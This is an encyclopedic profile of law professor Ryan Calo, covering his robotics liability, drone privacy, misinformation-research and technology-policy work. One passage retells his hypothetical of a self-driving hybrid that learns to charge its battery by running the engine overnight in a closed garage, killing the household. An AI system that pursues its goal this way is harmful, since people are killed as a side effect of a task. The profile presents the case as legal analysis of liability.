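# Ryan Calo: from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society to technology law at the University of Washington

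## How did Calo come to technology law, and what came of the Stanford years?

Ryan Calo is an American law professor at the University of Washington who writes about privacy, robotics and artificial intelligence. His field is law and technology, the study of how law should respond to and shape particular technologies.

Calo graduated from Dartmouth College with a degree in philosophy in 1999. Before law school he investigated allegations of police misconduct in New York City, according to Stanford CIS's *Ryan Calo*, his biography at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). The later dates come from his CV, the University of Washington School of Law's *Ryan Calo*. He earned his law degree from the University of Michigan in 2005, with prizes in jurisprudence and American legal theory, and spent the next year clerking for Judge R. Guy Cole Jr. of the federal appeals court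 for the Sixth Circuit. From 2006 to 2008 he practised at the law firm Covington & Burling in Washington, D.C., where he advised companies on data security, privacy and telecommunications, according to *The law with Ryan Calo* (2010), an interview by the robotics site Robohub.

### Four years at Stanford

Calo was at CIS from 2008 to 2012. In press notices from about 2010, Stanford CIS called him first a residential fellow and then a senior research fellow. By that September he was running the centre's Consumer Privacy Project, and by April 2012 he was Director of Privacy and Robotics. Stanford CIS's *EPIC Welcomes New Advisory Board Members and New Board Members* (2012) used that title when it announced that he had joined the advisory board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

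Calo's work on privacy and his work on robots were closer together than that title suggests. *People Can Be So Fake* (2010) argued that privacy scholars had focused on what machines do with information and had missed how a machine that imitates a person affects whoever is in front of it. Its opening example is Ms. Dewey, a video librarian on a Microsoft search page who tapped on the screen when users dawdled. People react to such a figure even though they know it is not real. In one experiment that Calo relies on, half the subjects answered a career guidance program with a talking face, and the other half answered a plain text version. Although the researchers carefully explained that the face was simulated and that no human would see the answers, the face group presented themselves more favourably, disclosed less and skipped some questions. Calo reasoned that if such machines filled homes,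 cars and phones, people would lose the sense of being alone, and perhaps the nerve to look up an embarrassing symptom. Encryption cannot help, because the harm does not depend on any data leaving the room. He also saw a use for the effect, which he called "visceral notice". A face at the point where a website collects data might warn people better than a privacy policy that hardly anyone reads. The argument would be weaker if people got used to the machines. Calo thought the evidence suggested they would not, but granted that only more research could settle it. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal academics recommend new scholarship, called the article excellent.

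The Stanford work also covered driverless cars. In March 2011 CIS and Stanford's Center for Automotive Research were offering a fellowship in Legal Aspects of Autonomous Driving, according to Andy's *Fellowship Opportunity* (2011), a post to a mailing list on highway automation. Stanford CIS reported that Bryant Walker Smith, a fellow at both centres, taught a course of the same name. The Wikipedia article *Ryan Calo* names Calo as the programme's founder, but neither his CV nor his Stanford biography lists it, so the evidence that he founded it is thin. He certainly followed the subject, and Forbes quoted him on Nevada's driverless car bill, according to Stanford CIS's *Robotics As Social And Legal Policy*.

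### Who pays when a home robot hurts someone?

In 2009 Calo was writing a paper that grew out of a panel on robots and the law he had organised with Dan Siciliano. The *Maryland Law Review* published it as *Open Robotics* in 2011. In it, Calo asked whether American injury law would push manufacturers into building less useful robots. He chose this commercial question over the ones that then dominated the subject, which were robot rights and the legal responsibility of autonomous machines.

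Calo mostly equates being less useful with being closed. A closed robot is an appliance that does a set job, runs only its maker's software and has hardware its owner cannot alter. His standard example is the Roomba vacuum cleaner. An open robot has no set function, accepts software from outsiders and has parts the owner can swap. Many robots fall in between, and one company can sell both kinds. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, brought out a version for tinkerers, the Create, because so many customers were hacking the original.

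Calo borrowed the case for openness from the history of the personal computer, and particularly from the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who calls a technology "generative" when outsiders can put it to uses its makers never planned. New uses attract buyers, who in turn attract more programmers. Calo had some early evidence that robots might develop the same way. The start-up Willow Garage gave researchers several of its PR2 robots, and within months a Berkeley laboratory had one folding towels. He uses AIBO, Sony's robot dog, as a warning. When owners began trading home-made AIBO programs online, Sony sent a legal threat to a popular fan site, and Calo writes that the company arguably never recovered from the backlash before it dropped the product in 2006. But the newspaper story he cites for the closure attributes it to Sony's finances, which weakens his example.

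Calo explains why nobody sues Microsoft when Word freezes and loses a term paper. American courts upheld broad disclaimers of warranty and applied the economic loss doctrine, which limits a customer to the terms of the sales contract when a faulty product has cost only money. Robots would lack this advantage because it depends on nobody getting hurt. Once a glitch causes physical damage, courts let lawsuits proceed, as they did over faulty navigation charts after a fatal plane crash, over radiation machines, and over a vehicle's fuel system. Those computer systems were all closed, with a known job and an easily identified maker. In a 2010 blog post, *Will Robots Be 'Generative'?*, Calo summed up the problem by writing that things change "when Word can touch you".

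Calo thought the law had no ready answer for a machine that combined openness with physical force. A manufacturer cannot warn against uses that nobody has invented yet. Investigators may be unable to tell whether the hardware, the operating system or one of several downloaded programs caused an accident. The company can hardly use the usual defence that a customer misused or modified the machine, because it sold the machine for any use and built it to be modified. Early buyers would also include elderly and disabled people, who would make sympathetic plaintiffs against wealthy companies. Calo worried less that manufacturers would lose such cases than that they would avoid the risk by selling locked, limited machines instead.

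Congress had protected industries from lawsuits before, and he went through three of them for a model. In 1994, with the makers of small planes in deep financial trouble, it passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act. Calo presents this as blanket immunity lasting eighteen years and rejects it for robots, because a manufacturer that nobody can sue has less reason to build carefully. (The act is narrower than he makes it sound. It bars most suits only once a plane or part is more than eighteen years old, so the maker of a new plane still answers for it.)

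He preferred the other two. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 generally stops people from suing gun makers over what criminals do with guns. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops people from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Congress passed it after a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for defamation on its bulletin boards, and Calo thinks the law arguably made the modern internet possible. Neither law is a close parallel. Defamatory posts don't cause physical injury, and the gun statute covers criminal or unlawful misuse, while Calo wanted to protect robot makers even where the owner had done nothing unlawful.

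He called his proposal selective immunity. An injured person could not sue the maker of an open robot where the injury resulted from:

1. the use to which the owner decided to put the robot, however mundane;
2. outside software that the owner decided to run (Calo's word is "nonproprietary");
3. the owner's decision to add or change hardware.

A victim could still recover if the robot was running the manufacturer's own program on unaltered hardware, or if negligent design of the platform caused all the damage. Calo was not inclined to extend the immunity to software developers, because they can usually foresee how people will use a program written for a particular purpose. He did not mean the immunity to be permanent, and Congress could revisit it once the industry had matured and settled on safety standards.

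Calo's own example is a "yard work" program that makes a robot break the neighbour's fence. Neither the owner nor the neighbour could sue the manufacturer. Similarly, if a household robot running an independent developer's table-clearing program swung its arm and broke a dinner guest's wrist, the guest could sue the developer, and perhaps the owner, but not the manufacturer. But if the guest's expert found that the arm ignores stop commands whatever program is running, the fault would be in the platform, and the guest could sue the manufacturer too.

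The hard case in between is one where the program commanded a dangerously fast swing and the manufacturer had fitted no speed limit. Calo proposed a presumption against suit unless the plaintiff can show that the problem was clearly related to the platform's design, so the guest would probably lose. This is awkward because his argument for immunity rests partly on how hard it is to work out which component caused an accident, and his rule leaves that difficulty to the injured person instead of the company.

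It also sharpens the main objection, that immunity weakens the incentive for safety. A manufacturer that can't be sued over other people's programs has less reason to build in the speed limit. Calo himself rejects blanket immunity for this reason. He notes that scholars disagree about how much liability improves safety, and that regulation and the wish to attract customers also encourage care. But he accepts that the prospect of a long trial and a costly verdict influences manufacturers, so he would keep them liable for careless platform design.

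Calo was defending the idea before the article existed. After press coverage in 2009, a few people thought he was proposing total immunity. He replied that November in a blog post, *Robotics & The Law*, that he wanted protection only from "certain theories of civil liability", chiefly those that fault a robot for the range of things it can do. He added that he was by no means certain he had found the right mechanism. The post also raises the idea of immunity for harm that a safety feature causes, modelled on Section 230's protection for websites that police their users. This immunity, which is not among the three barred claims of 2011, would have removed one reason not to fit the speed limit.

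Calo suggested that robot owners carry insurance so that victims could be compensated even if the owner had no money. The coverage would depend on how mobile, strong and autonomous the robot was and what its owner planned to do with it. But he recognized that an owner could insure a harmless robot and install a dangerous program the next day.

The article's legal analysis has held up better than its urgency, because the mass market that was expected to force the liability question has been slow to develop. In a newspaper profile that he posted as *Robots on the Rise* (2011), Calo expected robots to transform everyday life as much as the PC and the internet had, and *Open Robotics* opens with Honda's prediction that by 2020 it would sell as many robots as cars. In October 2026, Robohub reported that no robot system could yet reliably handle the whole laundry process and that even folding remained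 a challenge.

### Drones and the missing picture of a privacy violation

Police forces were already trying out drones in 2011, when Calo published *The Drone as Privacy Catalyst*, a short essay in the *Stanford Law Review*'s online edition. He predicted that surveillance drones would spread across the United States and that privacy law would do very little about it, but he argued that this might turn out well for privacy.

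The legal half of the essay is more solid than the rest. In 2011 the Federal Aviation Administration kept drones out of American skies by restricting unmanned aircraft, but it was under pressure to relax its rules. The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, offered little protection against drone surveillance. It protects people where they have a reasonable expectation of privacy, and they generally have none in public or in the parts of their property that a passer-by or a pilot can see. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that police had not conducted a search when they flew a private plane over a suspect's backyard. A few years later it admitted evidence that an officer in a helicopter had seen through missing roof panels in a greenhouse.

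Drones might face even less scrutiny than pilots do. Courts have allowed police dogs to sniff luggage because the dog reveals only contraband, and a drone that scans for drug chemicals and alerts an officer only when it finds some seems much the same. The best precedent for limiting drones, *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), restricts thermal imaging and similar devices that are "not in general public use", so it may not apply if drones become as common as Calo expected. He noted another possible limit in a 2010 appeals court decision, which held that enough public surveillance, taken together, can amount to a search.

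His optimism comes from how easily people can picture a drone invading their privacy. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis launched American privacy law with an article on journalists who used the new instantaneous cameras to photograph society weddings. Readers could picture the man in the bushes and the mortified bride. There is nothing to picture in a modern violation, such as when two records are matched on a distant server or one obscure advertiser buys another. Calo thinks this is partly why the law has stalled. A drone over the street is visible and unsettling, and people would feel watched whatever the operator did with the footage, the same reaction he had described in *People Can Be So Fake*. He hoped the backlash would extend beyond drones to the legal doctrines that permit them.

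A backlash against drones might not lead to broader privacy law. Calo himself complains that American privacy statutes tend to address single abuses, such as the law on video rental records, which Congress passed after journalists got hold of a Supreme Court nominee's rental list. By that pattern, anger about drones would produce rules about drones. He also conceded that a government could avoid the backlash by introducing drones gradually, or by using only models that people on the ground cannot detect, though he thought a sudden influx more likely. John Villasenor took up the argument in *Scientific American*, in a piece excerpted as Stanford CIS's *The Drone Threat To Privacy*, and judged that even if a backlash came, it was unclear what form the new protections would take. Calo continued to work on the subject after leaving Stanford, and took part in a Senate hearing on drones in 2013.

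### We Robot

Calo also founded We Robot, an annual conference on robotics law and policy, with Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami and Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa. Stanford CIS dates the founding to 2011, while the University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* dates it to 2012 and credits Froomkin alone.

Documents from the time date the first meeting to 21 and 22 April 2012, in Coral Gables, Florida. The organisers were at work by November 2011, when Calo posted the call for papers, *We Robot* (2011), and mentioned that he was on the programme committee. Froomkin chaired the programme at his own law school, which may explain Miami's version of who founded the conference. But netwars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026), from a blogger who has written up nearly every meeting, names all three men as founders.

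The conference aimed to bring engineers and lawyers together before disputes arose. The call for papers set out an unusual format: a discussant, rather than the author, would present each paper in at most ten minutes, and the author would have five minutes to respond before general discussion. According to the programme, the University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2012* (2012), one session directly addressed the problem discussed in *Open Robotics*, with a paper by F. Patrick Hubbard on liability for physical injury from "sophisticated robots". Calo moderated a panel on social issues, where Kate Darling spoke on extending legal rights to social robots. Kerr co-wrote two papers, one of them on lethal autonomous robots.

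Stanford hosted the second conference, titled "Getting Down to Business". Calo's announcement, in Boing Boing's *Call for papers* (2012), invited papers on the immediate commercial prospects of personal robots, drones, driverless cars, telepresence and robotic surgery, as well as demonstrations of prototypes. The announcement went out in November 2012, the year Calo left Stanford for the University of Washington.

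## What posts has Calo held at the University of Washington, and what has Calo helped to found there?

Calo joined the University of Washington (UW) School of Law in Seattle as an assistant professor in 2012. He still held that rank in late 2016, according to Oregon Business' *Lane Powell Honors the Past While Preparing for the Future of Technology*. He then became an associate professor, the title given in his Animal Law Conference speaker biography, and later a full professor. The last promotion came no later than July 2024, since a UW profile from between his third and fourth Senate appearances already lists him as a full professor.

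He also belongs to two other parts of the university. An adjunct appointment at UW is a secondary affiliation for a professor whose main post is in another department, whereas at most American universities an adjunct is a part-time teacher. It carries no vote or tenure in the second department. A joint appointment is a fuller commitment that makes a professor a member of both departments.

Calo's appointment at the Information School began as a courtesy one. New America, a think tank where he was a fellow, listed him as an assistant professor there "by courtesy", while the law firm Lane Powell called him an adjunct, apparently meaning the same thing. He now holds a joint appointment, and UW News' *Q&A* (2026) described him that September as a professor in both the School of Law and the Information School. He is also an adjunct at the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering.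 According to Law Practice Today, he held a courtesy appointment in mechanical engineering at Oregon State University for a time.

### Two named chairs

Biographies of Calo name different chairs because he has held two. A donor funds an endowed professorship with a gift, which the university invests, and the income supports whoever holds the title. The UW College of Engineering's *Guidelines for Endowed Chairs and Professorships* (2005) give the purpose as recruiting and keeping scholars with outstanding records. According to UW Medicine, the university's Board of Regents makes the final choice of holder.

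By late 2016 Calo was the first Lane Powell and D. Wayne Gittinger Professor. He is now the Virginia and Prentice Bloedel Professor, according to the UW School of Law staff directory and the Electronic Privacy Information Center's website. His CV and Stanford CIS biography still give the older title. Both mention his Senate testimony of July 2024, so he probably changed chairs between that month and the end of 2025.

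The first chair required Calo to keep the firm, Lane Powell, informed about technology policy, and he gave the keynote at its seminar for start-ups. He credited the firm's support for his being able to "drop everything" and go to Washington to testify about augmented reality. That support calls for some caution, because the firm's clients ranged from two-person start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, and some of them may well have had a stake in the rules he was discussing with senators. But the firm's announcement gave it no say in his research.

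### The Tech Policy Lab

Calo came to the field without formal training in engineering. He told Oregon Business that it is very difficult to make progress on these issues without working across disciplines, and all three bodies he helped found at UW bring departments together.

Calo started the Tech Policy Lab in 2013 with Batya Friedman of the Information School and Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer security researcher. Its purpose, in his words, is to help policymakers make "wise and responsible decisions for the future". Law students work there with students of computing and information science, and the lab has robots and a virtual reality system.

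The CV on the UW School of Law website puts the lab's research budget at $500,000 to $800,000 a year. It lists seven fields that the lab draws on, including urban design and computational linguistics. In 2021 the lab presented *Telling Stories*, a collection of fictional stories about artificial intelligence.

Oregon Business also lists a White House event among the results of Calo's work. In May 2016, UW hosted the first of four public AI workshops that the Obama administration held around the country. The questions ranged from whether robots would deliver the mail to whether AI in hospitals would take people's jobs.

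### The Center for an Informed Public

Calo founded the Center for an Informed Public (CIP) with Chris Coward, Emma Spiro, Kate Starbird and Jevin West, and was the law professor in the group. It opened in December 2019, with West as its first director. The CIP has a larger budget than the lab and has caused far more controversy. Starbird, who studies how rumours spread online, has taken most of the public criticism.

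According to University of Nevada, Reno's *Jevin West*, the centre's mission is to resist strategic misinformation, promote an informed society and strengthen democratic discourse. Researchers usually use "misinformation" for falsehoods spread by accident and "disinformation" for those spread on purpose, and the centre studies both. Calo said at the time, in Stanford CIS's *Confronting the global 'crisis' of misinformation*, that the problem was too big for any one centre and that he wanted the CIP to help "congeal a field around it". His CV gives the centre's research budget as $2.2 million a year.

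Some of the centre's work is public education. Its MisinfoDay programme trains people to judge what they read online, and groups in Iowa and California have adopted it, according to the University of Washington. Librarians at Des Moines University adapted the activities for medical students, who will meet patients with false beliefs about their health. One activity is the Euphorigen Investigation, an escape-room-style game that the centre built with the company Puzzle Break. The organisers reported profound discussions, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether anyone got better at spotting falsehoods.

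### "Academic freedom is in peril"

In July 2024 Calo and Starbird published "Academic freedom is in peril" in *Science*. By then misinformation researchers had been under political and legal pressure for more than a year.

The pressure included burdensome public records requests, summonses to testify before Congress, and online threats that followed the bad publicity, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*. Starbird received a death threat. A federal lawsuit in Louisiana named her as a defendant and accused researchers of taking part in a "mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program", according to the news report *Attacked by conservatives, UW misinformation researcher gears up for 2024*. The university stood by the work but described its legal costs as "significant".

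Researchers writing in Lawfare before the 2024 election described a chilling effect, saying that prominent people in their field had gone silent because of legal stress and pressure from their own institutions. These researchers have an interest in the dispute, and silence is hard to count, though the lawsuits and summonses are easier to verify. Starbird, at least, did not go quiet. "We're not buckling and won't be bullied," she wrote in 2023. When the Stanford Internet Observatory, a partner in some of this research, faltered in 2024, UW said it would carry on.

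The critics' main charge is that academics censored views they disliked by labelling them misinformation and then working with the government and social media companies to suppress them. Soundside's *UW will continue disinformation research as Stanford program falters* reported that some Republicans in Congress and conservative groups saw the research as a violation of their First Amendment rights. A conservative pundit and a vaccine skeptic had sued researchers at Stanford and UW, represented by lawyers from America First Legal, a group led by former Trump adviser Stephen Miller. Starbird and her colleagues deny the censorship charge.

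The charge is hard to prove legally because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies or scholars. The plaintiffs need to show that officials were behind the removal of posts, or that the researchers were acting for those officials. UW is a public university, so it is closer to the government than Stanford is. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a related case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, about federal officials' contacts with the platforms. It ruled that the people suing lacked standing because they had not shown an injury that the court could trace to those officials and remedy, so it did not decide whether the contacts were lawful.

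Racket News' *FOIA Files* raises another criticism, which does not depend on the law. It asks how researchers who set out to resist disinformation decide what is true. Researchers can trace how a rumour travels without deciding whether it is right, so the question has more force when the centre tries to change minds, as it did during the pandemic by working with medical professionals to reduce vaccine hesitancy among people expecting a child. The centre had to take a side in that work, and it could point to medical evidence for its position, but that evidence won't reassure someone who distrusts the medical authorities.

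Calo appears in this criticism mostly through his email. Racket News obtained messages the founders exchanged before the centre opened. In one, West hoped it would become "the go-to place for direction on these kinds of events". In another, Calo told his colleagues about two Facebook employees he had met at a conference in Berkeley, whose job was to get academics access to the company's data. The messages show that the founders wanted public influence and a working relationship with Facebook. Calo's message is weak evidence of censorship, though, because it is about getting data for research, not taking posts down.

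Calo was still complaining about access in March 2026, when he told UW News that researchers often cannot get data from the platforms and that many who try receive a cease and desist letter. He has also sat on the board of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, so he does not fit the picture of a purely partisan campaign very well.

Journalists and citizens are entitled to see how a public university spends its money and whom its staff talk to, and Racket's articles depend on that right. But a small research group can spend months answering records requests, whatever the motive behind them.

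### Society + Technology at UW

From autumn 2021 to June 2022, Calo chaired a task force on technology and society for the university's president and provost. He later co-founded Society + Technology at UW, which launched in 2025 and has a similar focus. It is meant to connect people across UW's three campuses who already work on the social effects of technology, including questions of justice, while the lab and the CIP each do their own research.

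The initiative's first concrete product was a map of the centres, labs and individuals at the university doing this kind of research. Calo told UW News that the initiative spent a whole year identifying them. The map could be useful because a law professor in Seattle may not know that someone on the Tacoma campus is studying the same problem. It is too early to say whether it has led to research that would not have happened otherwise.

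### Teaching and the World Bank

Since he arrived, Calo has taught torts, a standard first-year course on the injury law that *Open Robotics* draws on. He taught administrative law from 2019 to 2021, and in 2023 he added a course on technology policy and ethics.

Calo won the Philip A. Trautman award for first-year Professor of the Year in 2014 and 2017. The award honours Trautman, a UW professor who taught for more than 50 years, according to Summit Law Group's *Jeff Feldman Named Professor of the Year by University of Washington*. The *Washington Law Review* gave Calo its faculty award in 2019. He also chaired the We Robot conference at UW in September 2022.

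Since 2022 Calo has chaired the World Bank's Privacy External Review Board, which reviews privacy appeals. His UW News profile calls him a "privacy judge" for the bank. On the board he helps apply existing rules, whereas in most of his public work he tells lawmakers what the rules should be.

### Testimony to the Senate

Calo has given testimony to the United States Senate four times:

- **20 March 2013, Judiciary Committee:** drones, police use of them and privacy.
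- **16 November 2016, Commerce Committee:** augmented reality, which overlays digital images or information on a person's view of the real world. Lane Powell's announcement wrongly places this hearing before the Judiciary Committee.
- **9 April 2020, Commerce Committee:** the use of big data against the coronavirus. This was a "paper hearing", with written statements in place of a meeting.
- **11 July 2024, Commerce Committee:** privacy and AI, where he called for a comprehensive federal privacy law.

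As well as giving warnings, Calo stressed around the time of the 2016 hearing that augmented reality could help people with disabilities by giving them information that their senses cannot. That June he had also spoken to a committee of the German parliament about how robots would affect the economy, work and society.

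## What do Calo's main works since 2012 argue?

Calo published his fullest account of why robots would create legal problems a year before he spoke to the German committee about them. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) starts with cyberlaw, the field that developed around the internet in the 1990s. Calo argues that its disputes came from the qualities that set the internet apart from earlier technology. For instance, people could suddenly reach each other at almost no cost, so a court had to decide whether a Pennsylvania company could sue a Californian one in Pennsylvania because people there could open the Californian company's website. He expected robots to raise different legal questions because their qualities differ from the internet's.

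### Three qualities of robots

Calo defines a robot as a machine that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. A laptop with a camera is not a robot because it doesn't act on the world. He argues that robots have three distinctive qualities.

Embodiment means that software can now cause physical harm, the problem that Calo had already raised in *Open Robotics*.

Calo uses "emergence" to mean useful behaviour that a machine's makers did not specify and may not foresee. He prefers the word to "autonomy", which suggests that the machine intends what it does. Engineers want emergence because it produces solutions that people would miss. Gillette reportedly got a patentable toothbrush design from a program with emergent behaviour.

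Social valence is the tendency to treat robots as if they were alive. One American soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot. Tort law does not compensate people who get hurt saving their possessions, or even their pets. Calo asks whether that rule still makes sense when people's attachment to a robot is deep and predictable, and he thinks the law may need a new category between person and thing.

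His clearest example of the trouble with emergence is a hypothetical in a 2018 column for *Communications of the ACM*. Designers program driverless hybrid cars to save fuel and let them experiment. After about a month, one car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery. It runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage to charge the battery, and the fumes kill the household.

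To win a negligence case, the relatives must show that the manufacturer was careless and that the deaths were the kind of harm that made its conduct careless. Both steps depend on what the company should have foreseen. Its lawyers will say that the designers tested for collisions and that nobody imagined a car starting itself at night. The relatives could instead sue over a defective product without proving carelessness, but Calo points out that foreseeability matters there too. He worries about "victims without perpetrators", people hurt by a machine for whose injuries the law can hold nobody responsible.

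The relatives might still win. American judges usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact chain of events, and everyone knows that an engine running in a closed garage can kill. But if judges reason this way about every surprise, foreseeability no longer limits liability. Calo suggested that tort law might come to rely less on foreseeability and more on keeping risks tolerable, as environmental regulation does. He also raised the possibility of making it a minor crime to deploy a machine capable of a particular harm, if that harm then happens.

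Jack Balkin of Yale Law School replied in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He called Calo's account "just terrific" but rejected its starting point, that a technology has essential qualities. Thirty years earlier, he wrote, people might have said that the essential thing about a mobile phone was making calls away from home. He argued that what matters about a technology depends on how people use it, which changes over time. Software can also do harm that isn't physical, as when a trading program wrecks a market, and he argued that physical harm stands out to lawyers only because judges and Congress had already limited liability for these other harms.

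Balkin also argued that a robot's unpredictability comes from more than clever algorithms, because many people build its hardware, operating system and apps, and updates continue after the sale. He expected owners to take credit for what their robots created but blame emergence for any damage. In place of social valence, he proposed the "substitution effect", in which people let robots stand in for humans or animals, but only for some purposes. For example, a government might send robots to war because they have no families and don't come home in body bags.

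Balkin is more convincing than Calo on embodiment. Several of Calo's examples have no body, including a program that bought random items on Amazon, and people have since become attached to chatbots that communicate only through text and voice. Calo's argument about emergence is stronger, since Balkin agrees that emergence makes responsibility hard to assign. Cofone (2018) kept Calo's three headings but divided emergence into agency and unpredictability.

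### The robotics commission

*The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, argues that the government lacks the experts to deal with robotics. Calo begins with Toyota customers' complaints that their cars sped up on their own, sometimes fatally. Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for an electronic cause. The department's road safety agency could not untangle the software, so the department asked NASA for help and announced in February 2011 that NASA had found no such cause. Calo argues that regulators cannot turn to NASA every time a machine malfunctions.

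The episode was less conclusive than Calo suggests. NASA's engineers had said they could not rule out an electronic cause, and in October 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after an expert witness blamed the software. If anything, this supports Calo's argument, because borrowing experts once had not settled the question.

Calo gave other examples of agencies struggling. The Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years considering radios that choose their own frequency. The Food and Drug Administration may have moved too quickly on surgical robots by treating them much like ordinary keyhole surgery. He proposed a small commission of engineers and lawyers that would fund research, advise other agencies and lawmakers, and file briefs in court cases. It would not write or enforce rules, at least at first.

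Calo accepted that existing bodies, such as the White House science office, could in theory hold this expertise, but he thought scattering it would make less and less sense as robots became more common. The novelist Cory Doctorow had objected that he could not think of a legal principle that would suit robots but not computers. Calo answered that robots act physically. He added that even if robots are just computers, few civilian officials understand them. The second answer is stronger because it doesn't depend on distinguishing robots from computers.

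*Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, questioned whether an advisory body would stay advisory. The doubt had some basis, since Calo wanted the "kernel" of an agency that could one day regulate "in earnest". Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) criticized him for leaving out existing federal efforts, such as the National Robotics Initiative and a robotics caucus in Congress. Those efforts narrow the gap he described, though a caucus does not help judges decide cases involving software.

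Calo made the case again in *Scientific American* that November, according to Gallagher Law Library's *A Federal Robotics Commission?* (2014), and again in the 2015 article. Congress never created the commission. He still makes the underlying complaint, and told UW News in 2026 that government needs "truly top-notch expertise". A footnote in the Brookings paper had mentioned reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress, as another way to get that expertise. Calo's 2025 book takes up that idea.

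### Shoppers and government agencies

*Digital Market Manipulation*, published in the *George Washington Law Review* in 2014, is about companies that exploit their customers' irrational habits. Shops have long done this with prices like $9.99. Calo argued that online sellers can go much further, because they record what customers do, design everything customers see and choose when to approach them. They could learn a person's weakness and when it is strongest. In 2013, a marketing agency had already advised beauty brands to advertise when women feel least attractive. Calo knew that the law can't ban persuasion, so he focused on systematic, personalised efforts by companies whose interests conflict with the customer's. He suggested that companies set up review boards for consumer research, like those that universities use for experiments on people, though a company's own board may be reluctant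 to block a profitable technique. He also suggested that companies offer paid versions of free services so that they depend less on exploiting data.

Calo wrote *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) with Danielle Citron, a privacy scholar at the University of Virginia. Earlier scholars, including Citron, had asked how to make government software respect people's right to a fair hearing. Calo and Citron ask why an agency that runs on such software should have its power at all. Legislatures hand authority to agencies, and courts have often deferred to them, because agencies are supposed to be expert and able to adapt. An agency that hands its decisions to a program its staff cannot explain has given up both advantages. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that many disabled people received, and a lawsuit exposed mistakes in how the system handled conditions such as cerebral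 palsy. Calo and Citron want agencies to adopt software only where it adds to the staff's expertise. The argument is weaker for routine work, such as checking that a form is complete, where staff exercised little expertise even before automation.

### The 2025 book

*Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach*, a short book from Oxford University Press, began when a junior scholar asked an email list of internet law professors for a book on how to do law and technology. Nobody replied for a day or two, and then someone suggested a 1973 book by Laurence Tribe. Calo told the story to Justin Hendrix in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (2025), an interview for Tech Policy Press.

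The book defines technology as "physical or digital artifacts and systems intended to alter human affordances". An affordance is what a thing lets a person do, given that person's abilities and situation. Stairs, for example, let some people reach the next floor and stop others. The definition leaves out recipes, management techniques and the law itself, which some scholars call a technology. Calo gives the definition so that readers know what he is talking about, and he doesn't claim that scholars who define technology differently are wrong.

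Calo argues that technology misleads lawyers in three ways: it seems inevitable, it hides the people responsible for it, and it seems impossible or unwise to regulate.

Calo uses the Amish as a counterexample to the idea that new technology is inevitable. They ask whether a device suits their community before they accept it, while American lawyers tend to assume that it will arrive and that their job is to deal with the consequences. Lawmakers also focus on whichever version of a technology a company shows them. At Calo's first Senate hearing, in 2013, a harmless-looking drone that could fly for fifteen minutes sat on the table throughout. He thinks it distracted the senators from their constituents' worries about aerial surveillance in general.

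### What happened in Nevada

Calo's main example of this mistake is Nevada's driverless car law. He told Hendrix that Google persuaded the state to pass it and that legislators wrote it around Google's car. The law covered any computer that did a driver's job. Luxury carmakers then noticed that cars with self-parking or adaptive cruise control might need a special licence plate and a $10 million bond, and within a year Nevada had to repeal the law and start over.

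The records support him on the poor definition, but not on the bond or the timing of the repeal. The bill passed on 17 June 2011, according to the Nevada Legislature's *NV AB511* (2011). It defined artificial intelligence very loosely, as using computers to "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". But the text in Blackman's *Nevada's Autonomous Car Law* (2012) shows that an autonomous vehicle also had to use sensors and GPS and drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator", so adaptive cruise control would hardly qualify. Self-parking came closer to qualifying, and Calo had warned about it before the bill passed, in the blog post *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* (2011).

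Nevada corrected this by regulation within a year. From 1 March 2012, its *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012) excluded parking assistance, adaptive cruise control and similar systems. It required a bond only from those testing driverless cars: $1 million for up to five vehicles, $2 million for six to ten and $3 million for more.

The legislature replaced the definition in June 2013, almost two years after the first law, and kept the rest of the chapter with amendments. The carmakers supported the change and did not complain that the bond was too high. Their lobbyist asked for $5 million, to stop amateurs from converting cars in their garages, according to the Nevada Senate Committee on Transportation's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013). The legislature agreed, and Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.060* (2014) requires that amount in insurance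 or security. None of these rules set a bond of $10 million.

The corrected story still shows the danger of drafting a law around one product, but it also shows that a state agency repaired the damage in under nine months, using powers the same law had given it. In 2014 Calo blamed the problem on a lack of expertise, which fit the case for a commission, but by 2025 he blamed it on the fixation on Google's car.

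### Who is responsible, and can anyone regulate?

Technology also makes it hard to see who is responsible. Wu (2026), in *Book review*, quotes Calo's observation that technology "means someone else not present is participating". Designers, sellers and users each take part in what a machine does, so each can blame the others. The book raises strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of carelessness, as one way to concentrate responsibility again. This is quite a change of emphasis from *Open Robotics*, where Calo worried that too much liability would stifle the industry. Strict liability would not fully solve the case of the car in the garage unless lawmakers also relaxed the requirement that the harm be foreseeable.

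In the book, Calo calls it a myth that new technology is too complicated for lawmakers to regulate, or that it moves too fast for them. He points out that the European Union has regulated it. Wu thinks the difficulties are real, and cites conflicting definitions in Europe's laws and an AI law that did not easily cover general-purpose systems like ChatGPT. But Wu agrees that the difficulties don't justify doing nothing.

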